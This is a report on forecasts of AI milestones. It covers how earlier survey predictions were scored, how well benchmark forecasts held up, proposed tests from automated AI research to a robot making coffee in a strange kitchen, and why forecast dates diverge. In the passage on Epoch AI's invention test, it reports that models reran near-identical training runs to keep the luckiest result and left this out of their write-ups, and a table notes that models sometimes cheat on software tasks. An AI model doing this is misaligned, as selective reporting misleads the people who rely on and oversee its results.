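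The Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that the winner navigated by itself, but that about 60% of the robots were remote-controlled. A remote-controlled robot, also from Honor, finished faster, in 48:19, but the scoring rules favoured autonomous robots. The 2016 wording does not mention remote control. Racing a remote-controlled robot against a person would mostly test the robot's legs, so the winner's slower time is better evidence about AI.

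The winning time in the race fell by more than two thirds in a year, from 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds in 2025. Anyone judging from the 2025 result could reasonably have thought that the milestone was many years away. In August 2026 another humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that robot builders regard sprinting as the easy part of the problem.

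The laundry forecast supports the roboticists' view. The median forecast for laundry was 2022, six years before the one for the race. In 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them, but far more slowly than a shop employee would. A runner repeats nearly the same movement thousands of times, while every shirt in a pile is crumpled differently and changes shape when touched.

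In February 2023, Levermore judged that the school essay milestone had not been met. The following month, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had received the highest grade in AP US History, an American high school exam that includes essays. The survey also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 these were programs that looked for copied passages, so they would be unlikely to flag newly written text. Software that tries to recognise AI writing came later and would be a different test.

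The song and the novel are harder to judge because success depends on more than quality. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated country song, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. A few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart because few people still buy downloads, so this is weak evidence that the song could have reached the main Top 40. But a song that fails to chart may still be good enough, since hits also need publicity and often a famous singer. A bestselling novel is also hard to judge because an author who used AI might not admit it.

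The mathematical milestones were the biggest surprises. AI met the Putnam milestone about 24 years before the median forecast, and was proving publishable theorems 33 years before. But the survey's theorem milestone also required the machine to come up with the statements it proved, and people chose the problems for OpenAI's model.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who gives something a 30% chance isn't simply wrong if it happens. Researchers therefore judge a large set of forecasts together, often with the Brier score, which is the average of

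(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose you give a task a 70% chance. If it happens, your score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, your score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Saying 50% every time always gives 0.25.

Levermore scored the forecasts in February 2023 and judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been met, while the researchers had expected about nine. He used the answers of respondents who had been asked for dates, and allowed labs a year to carry out a task once it became feasible. He rounded each forecast down to the highest probability whose date had passed. For example, if the typical respondent gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, he counted the forecast as 10%. His verdicts give the following totals.

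| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Tasks met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The sum is 6.80, and dividing by 32 tasks gives a Brier score of 0.21, which Levermore calls fairly good. He also tested how the score would change if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to be achieved 1.5 times as fast. Both scores were worse, at about 0.27 and 0.29, so the researchers' overall sense of the speed of progress was about right for those years.

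The researchers did much less well at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost exactly as well as their forecasts. This comparison is slightly unfair to the researchers, because rounding turned forecasts of 20% or 30% into 10%. Their ordering did contain some information, since Levermore got a worse score, 0.31, when he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random. That was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27.

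### Verdicts that could go either way

Levermore's score depends on some difficult judgements. He gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks met. An earlier version of his analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gave a Brier score of 0.19. He then changed two verdicts after discussing them with readers. He decided that AlphaStar had not met the StarCraft milestone, but this didn't affect the score because the forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 either way. He also decided that AI could now explain its moves in games. The forecast for that was 10%, so the change added 0.80 to the total and raised the Brier score to 0.21.

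Other verdicts are just as debatable. Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as met by Agent57 in 2020, but Levermore does not. GPT-4's history grade came only a month after his cut-off, and OpenAI must already have had a model that could earn it. If both tasks count as met, the score rises to (6.80 + 1.60) / 32 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Some of his positive verdicts are doubtful too. In the Python task, the system was supposed to be given only a description of a sorted list and some examples, but models that write code have seen many sorting programs in training.

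The word "feasible" causes some of this trouble, because it requires a judgement about what a lab could have done. The 2019 survey's wording is easier to apply, but forecasters must also predict whether anybody will try. A company might be able to build the world's best Angry Birds player but see no reason to do so.

Over the first six and a half years, the researchers seem to have predicted roughly the right number of milestones, but not reliably which ones. Zhang and colleagues' earlier count was less favourable, though not significantly so. They calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied 3.9 of the milestones they tracked would be met by January 2022, but only two, poker and Atari, had been.

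### Text and mathematics early, hands late

In 2023 Levermore thought that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The gap between forecasts and progress has since become much wider in mathematics. Robots have become excellent runners, but the forecast that a robot would fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by 2022 was clearly wrong.

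Respondents to later surveys repeated the mistake about mathematics. In 2023, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem unaided. By 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems, but it is still unclear whether it has written a bestseller. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 and later surveys. Respondents to the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them, even though they expected HLMI sooner.

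One likely reason is Moravec's paradox, since people tend to judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard it is for them. Another reason is that the method behind most of the early successes did not yet exist. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, in 2017, a year after the survey. Nobody answering the survey could have known that one kind of system, trained mostly on text, would soon write essays and programs and later prove theorems.

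Researchers were also less aware of current progress than one might expect. Respondents surveyed in September and October 2019 gave AI an even chance of mastering all the Atari games by 2024. DeepMind announced Agent57 about six months later. The 2022 and 2023 surveys still included the poker task, and respondents' combined forecast put it in the future, years after Pluribus had beaten professionals. The question format may be partly responsible, since people asked how many years something will take may not think to answer "none". AI research is also now a very large field, and someone who works on medical images has no particular reason to follow poker programs.

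None of this shows whether the HLMI forecasts are too early or too late. Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between the dates people gave for HLMI and the dates they gave for individual milestones. HLMI also requires machines to do every task, so it can't arrive until they can do the last one. The huge error about the Putnam is therefore weak evidence about HLMI, while the error about laundry, where the researchers were too optimistic, may be more relevant. But AI that is very good at mathematics and programming might help engineers build better robots, which would speed up progress on the slow tasks too.

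### Forecasting one year ahead

One-year forecasts avoid some of these problems, because forecasters can see the methods labs are already using. Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. The 421 participants came mostly through its posts on X and its newsletter. They were mainly early in their careers, and they expected much faster AI progress than the researchers in the surveys did. Epoch AI analysed the results.

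| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

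The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast is slightly less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced while the survey was open that o3 had scored 24%, so some participants already knew about the jump.

The forecast for software repairs was seven points too high. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had stopped near 80%, since it believed that only 5% to 10% of the problems had errors. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found more faults than that, which could explain why scores stopped there. The forecasters may have judged the models' programming skill correctly but underestimated the flaws in the test.

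The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off, at 20 points too low. Based on the reasons some participants gave, Epoch AI thinks many of them predicted a low score because the tasks seemed hard, instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would attract unwelcome attention.

The participants did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months out of date. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But many participants also seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year, when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct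 figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that these questions were harder because there was less good data to extrapolate from. Benchmark scores are easier to forecast because they are recorded for every new model, but they are often proxies for what people most want to know.

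The half of participants who thought HLMI would arrive by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The meaning of HLMI is uncertain here. Epoch AI takes the survey's definition to include physical work, while AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as being better than humans at every cognitive task, which would not require physical work.

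Another group of experts was much too cautious about programming. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others to predict the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing.

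That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 hard problems. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, though no more than one each. With so few problems, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 percentage points. But the panel's organisers had already reported in September 2025 that both subject experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, including MMLU.

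## Which milestones are proposed next, and when are they expected?

Proposed milestones range from a day's programming to a football match against the World Cup winners. Their expected dates run from 2027 to after 2050, and forecasters sometimes disagree by decades about nearly the same milestone.

### Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success

The expert panel that underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro has also forecast when AI will reliably do a full day's programming. This means succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026 the median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 2037 among members of the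 public.

Another question in the same survey asked how long the best 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The experts' two answers also imply a sharp slowdown. If the horizon grows from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030, it doubles about once every three years, whereas it had been doubling every few months. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but others probably answered the two questions separately, without working out the growth rate their answers implied.

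AI has probably met the milestone already, or is about to. Getting from 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 hours takes log₂(8/3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings. That would have happened in early October 2026 at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or would happen in February 2027 at the older rate of one every seven months. This is an inference from the trend, not a measurement.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, also made a forecast for 2026 that soon seemed too low. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, more than double the previous record. The estimate was very rough, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software forecasts "already feel much too conservative".

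Meeting the milestone would show that a model usually succeeds at a clearly specified day's work, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the model performs on work inside a real company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared horizons predicted from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal use of AI. He found that, at 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If those ratios held for a model with a predicted horizon of eight hours, its horizon on the companies' real research work would be only 12 to 15 minutes. Mistakes in timing people can't easily explain such a large gap, since ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3. Most of the gap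 must come from differences between the tasks or from the way the benchmark horizons were predicted.

### Outperforming most professionals

The same panel forecast a much broader milestone, which it called AGI. To reach it, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals as they performed in 2025, so people who get better by using AI don't raise the standard.

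The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year in which more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

These dates would be later if they included the 20% chance that the milestone isn't met this century. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance assuming it is met this century has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 under that assumption, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The milestone might also be met some years before half the panel agrees that it has been, judging by the current argument about whether AGI exists.

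No current model is close to meeting the whole definition. Even the best agents fail most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, and Hong found none that met Epoch AI's employee standard. The word "every" makes the milestone especially hard to reach, because a system could outperform nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers and still fall short in one obscure occupation.

A system that met this standard could do most office work, so doing so would matter far more than another exam result. Meeting the standard would not show whether AI could do plumbing or nursing.

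### Replacing the best AI researchers

AI companies watch particularly closely for AI that can do AI research, because such AI might speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. No company is likely to face exactly this choice, so researchers test parts of the job instead.

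*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, tests how well a model chooses experiments. The model describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results. The model then chooses another experiment, repeating the process until it has used 40 hours of computing on one chip. The human experts worked with the same coding agent, so nobody gained an advantage by being a better programmer.

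The score, called the "compute multiplier", compares how much computing the best expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably chose better than the experts, although the margin is uncertain. A model's run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

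The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Efficiency can grow faster than quality because extra computing brings diminishing returns, so a modest improvement in results can look like a large improvement in efficiency. Suppose an expert's score rises by five points each time the computing doubles. A model that stays five points ahead matches the expert with half the computing, and one that stays ten points ahead needs only a quarter.

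*TasteVal* also examined whether models had new ideas. An AI grader sorted 540 of the models' submissions into those that tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, changed a known part or invented a new one, and it put none in the last group. The human experts didn't invent anything either, and 92% of their submissions only tuned or combined existing methods. The tasks seem to reward skilful use of known techniques, which much ordinary research also relies on.

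The tasks were unusually convenient because a scoring program quickly showed the researcher how well each attempt had done. When Jaffe and Sherburn, who created the test, hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experts might have slowed down just as much, since they didn't attempt the harder version.

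*TasteVal* gives each researcher a fixed problem, so it can't test whether a model chooses good problems. Anthropic's similarly named TASTE comes closer to testing this. It asks a model to pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred, for 92 pairs. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with the official answers 77% of the time. The best model in the original test, in August 2026, matched them 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so even this score is only about two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

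### Can AI invent a training method?

Epoch AI tested invention directly by asking two models to develop a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing. The human baseline was SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement that SDPO gives, and Claude Fable 5's achieved none. Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that a generous reading would give Sol 35%. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when they compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Sol also seems to have achieved this by copying older methods.

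Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Fable barely mentioned the repeats in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. *TasteVal* similarly found that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, while the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

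Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but didn't match its results. The difficulty was therefore in carrying out the idea as well as having it.

The results of *TasteVal* and Epoch AI's test of invention are compatible. A model may be very good at improving a known kind of solution when it gets a score after every attempt, but poor at finding a new kind. Epoch AI's test is also based on a single human paper, and the models Owen and Bye describe don't include Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in *TasteVal*.

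METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful.

### Forecasts for automated AI research

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

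Their most important new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then made the forecast in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027.
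- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff said they got from AI gave the middle of 2028.
- Running their own model of AI progress, and keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027.

These methods overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be small and much of the case for 2027 would disappear. In August, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance under the forecasters' own model. Either progress was very surprising, the model was wrong or the estimate was too high. The forecasters say they are not sure where their model went wrong.

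Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, expects a longer wait. In a debate in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI would improve itself until it was better than any human expert, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil's previous estimate was much later. In 2025, Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was another three decades away.

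If AI replaced the best AI researchers, that would show it can do a long, varied and partly creative job, but not that it can do every other job, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers and many of its results are quick to measure. The speed of later progress would also depend on the supply of chips for running experiments.

### A Nobel-level discovery

Hiroaki Kitano, a Japanese systems biologist, proposed in 2016 that researchers try to build an AI system that could make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. He later called this the Nobel Turing Challenge and set a target date of 2050. The system must do science at the level of the best human scientists with a high degree of autonomy, and other scientists should not be able to tell its work from a person's.

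AI has already contributed to a Nobel Prize, but without the autonomy that Kitano's challenge requires. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than people could. But people chose the problem, designed the system and decided what to do with its predictions.

The best candidates since then are mathematical proofs. The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are probably as important to mathematics as many Nobel-winning discoveries are to their fields. But there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and a proof doesn't require laboratory work. A discovery in medicine might take years of experiments, even if a machine came up with the idea quickly.

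In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in how fast they expected it to improve. Anthropic's staff can see models that the public can't. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and the staff benefit financially if others share their view.

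Waiting for an actual prize would be a poor way to settle the matter, because Nobel committees often take decades to recognise a discovery and give the science prizes only to people. A panel of scientists could judge sooner, but it would have to decide how important the discovery was and how much of the work the machine did. Credit for the Riemann proof has already been hard to divide.

### The two Metaculus questions

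Some milestones combine several tests, so that a system can't pass by being good at only one thing. The best known are two questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can publish forecasts. Forecasters predict when somebody will announce a "weakly general" AI in one question, and a fully general AI in the other. Each question has four tests, and a single system must pass them all.

| Question | Requirement | Standing in December 2026 |
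|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Close: language models have passed short tests, but the contest no longer runs |
| Weakly general | Get 90% on a hard set of Winograd puzzles | Very probably within reach; GPT-4 got 87.5% in 2023 |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, using pictures of the pages and fewer than ten SAT papers in training | Score easily reached; training condition very doubtful |
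| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours' play | Unclear |
| Fully general | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, in which people can send text, pictures and sound | No known attempt |
| Fully general | Assemble a detailed model car from its instructions, using a robot | No known success |
| Fully general | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | Average reached in 2024; the minimum is a problem |
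| Fully general | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably within reach |

Solving a Winograd puzzle means working out what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" must be the trophy.

Several requirements no longer work well. A language model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, so a very capable model could fail because of its training data. The Edinburgh team found errors in 57% of MMLU's virology questions. Not all of those errors make the official answer wrong, but a system that knew virology perfectly might still score below 75%, and memorising the mistakes would help it pass.

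The Montezuma's Revenge requirement tested whether a machine could learn quickly. A hundred hours of play is about 21.6 million frames, while Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion for the hardest of its Atari games. A modern language model has probably read guides to Montezuma's Revenge, so it could explore the rooms without discovering much for itself. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence that a machine can learn quickly.

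In early 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was about 2027 for the weaker question and the early 2030s for the stronger one. These forecasts depend partly on progress in AI and partly on whether anyone will run all four tests on one system. Passing the weaker question's tests would add little to what is already known about language models, but passing the stronger question's tests would show something new, mainly because they include the model car.

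### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet about ten AI tasks in December 2024. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks, so the last column is only an assessment of the public evidence.

| Task | Likely standing in December 2026 |
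|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Plausible, but no public test settles it |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Very likely met |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Likely met when the model can check sources |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Good evidence from ARC-AGI-3, but its games are simple and slow |
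| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Possible, but courts have repeatedly caught lawyers filing cases that AI made up |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description | Doubtful |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help | No accepted example |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help | No accepted example |
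| Make Nobel-quality, paradigm-shifting discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed; the best case is in mathematics |
| Turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | Close: Anthropic has done it for Fermat's Last Theorem |

Brundage wins only if AI fails at no more than two of the tasks. Even if AI does all the others, it must therefore also do at least one of these three: the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. A Nobel-quality discovery currently looks the most likely, although in 2024 most people would probably have called it the hardest task on the list.

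The stakes also favour Marcus. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if AI falls short, while Marcus gives only $2,000 if it succeeds. Brundage therefore needs at least a 20,000 / 22,000, or 91%, chance of winning to break even on average. If AI had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the seven easier tasks, its chance of meeting all seven would be 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%. The chances aren't independent, because a better model would help with all of the tasks, but Brundage still looks likely to lose even if AI does most of what the list describes.

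The result could depend on how the judges interpret "reliably". Very few programmers write 10,000 lines of code without a single bug, so the judges might hold AI to a standard that hardly any person meets. An AI that did eight of the tasks would show great breadth, although every task on the list is done on a screen.

### Coffee and football

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested a physical test in which a robot goes into an ordinary house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, the machine, the coffee and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, and others later adopted this as a possible test of general intelligence.

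No robot seems to have passed the coffee test in a systematic trial, but robots have done parts of it. In January 2024 the start-up Figure showed a humanoid robot putting a capsule into a coffee machine and starting it, but the capsule and the machine were already in front of it. In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens in homes that were not in their training data, although the robots still made mistakes.

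A company can film many attempts and publish the best, so one successful video wouldn't be enough. Passing in 20 randomly chosen houses would be much better evidence, though a robot that fails in one house out of seven would still have about a 5% chance of passing in all 20, since (6/7)²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The test has no well-known forecast. The closest task in the AI Impacts surveys is folding laundry, and the 2016 forecast for that was too optimistic.

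RoboCup, an annual robot football competition that Kitano helped to found, has the more ambitious goal of producing a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots that can beat the most recent World Cup winners under FIFA's official rules by the middle of the century. The first competition was in 1997, a few months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Its founders chose football because it lacks most of the features that made chess convenient for computers. The players all move at once, each sees only part of the pitch, and they have to cooperate without a central planner.

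The date is a goal, not a forecast. RoboCup's humanoids still play in small teams on small pitches and would have no chance against good human players. Honor's half-marathon robot suggests that speed will not be the main obstacle. Footballers also have to turn, tackle, control a moving ball and fall without hurting anybody. The world champions would also have to agree to play against heavy machines.

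### How good are these milestones?

Steve Newman said a milestone should be clear, indicate real impact, bear directly on the question of interest and have no degenerate solutions.

| Milestone | Clear and easy to judge? | Real impact? | Direct? | Hard to meet in a degenerate way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour software tasks | Mostly | Some | Partly; the tasks are tidy | No; models sometimes cheat |
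| 90th-percentile professionals | No; it needs a huge number of comparisons | Very large | Yes | Mostly |
| Replacing the best AI researchers | No; companies hold the evidence | Very large | Yes | Mostly |
| Nobel-level discovery | No | Large | Yes | Partly; people may have done the hard part |
| Metaculus questions | Mostly | Little | No | No |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | Partly; it needs judges | Mixed | Mixed | Mostly |
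| Coffee in a strange kitchen | Yes, with enough houses | Some | Yes, for housework | Yes |
| RoboCup's 2050 goal | Yes | Little | No | Only with limits on the robots' bodies |

The milestones that would matter most are also the hardest to judge. Nobody can score AI performance across every office job in the economy the way they can score a football match. RoboCup also needs a limit on the robots' physical abilities, like AlphaStar's cap on actions, because a robot that could kick the ball much harder than any person might win without playing good football.

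The coffee test comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It is very similar to doing the laundry in a stranger's house, which Newman proposed, and it is a close proxy for useful housework because a robot that can find its way around any kitchen could probably do other chores there. No single test is as good for AI that works on a computer. The closest alternative is to give the AI real work from many jobs and ask the people who would have to use the results to judge them, as Epoch AI did with its own staff.

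### Why the dates are so far apart

The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 25% chance that AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals by 2039, even assuming it does so this century. Different definitions can't explain the gap, because the AI Futures Project expects the harder milestone sooner.

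Timing explains some of it. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems and before METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The panel was also predicting when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, and that agreement could take time to form.

A larger source of disagreement is how to extend a trend. Suppose the 50% time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, and that AI could replace a company's programmers once the horizon reached one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to double 5.6 times. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach one working year around May 2028, and if it doubled every seven months, around the end of 2029. If the job requires a horizon of ten working years instead, those dates become May 2029 and late 2031.

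Nobody knows which horizon is the right one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a serious weakness of the method and say it isn't clear that any finite horizon would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will get faster. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research usually expect faster doublings, which can shorten the expected wait from decades to a few years.

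People also disagree about which missing ability will take longest to develop. In Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett discussed when AI would greatly accelerate economic growth. Erdil expected this to take at least 30 to 35 years and Barnett 10 to 15, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. They differed mainly because Erdil thought the basic abilities needed to act independently in the world would be much harder to build than specialised intelligence. People who expect the same methods to work for everything soon will therefore see results in mathematics as a sign of wider progress to come, but someone with Erdil's view can accept all of those results and still expect a long wait.

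The individual forecasts have also been unstable. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which was their single most likely year, but their median dates were later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved it to mid-2028, and by November the group expected AI to replace the researchers too in 2027. Erdil's dates have moved by more than a decade in under two years. It is sensible to change a forecast in response to evidence, but when careful forecasters move their dates by years within a few months, any single date they give should come with a very wide margin of error.
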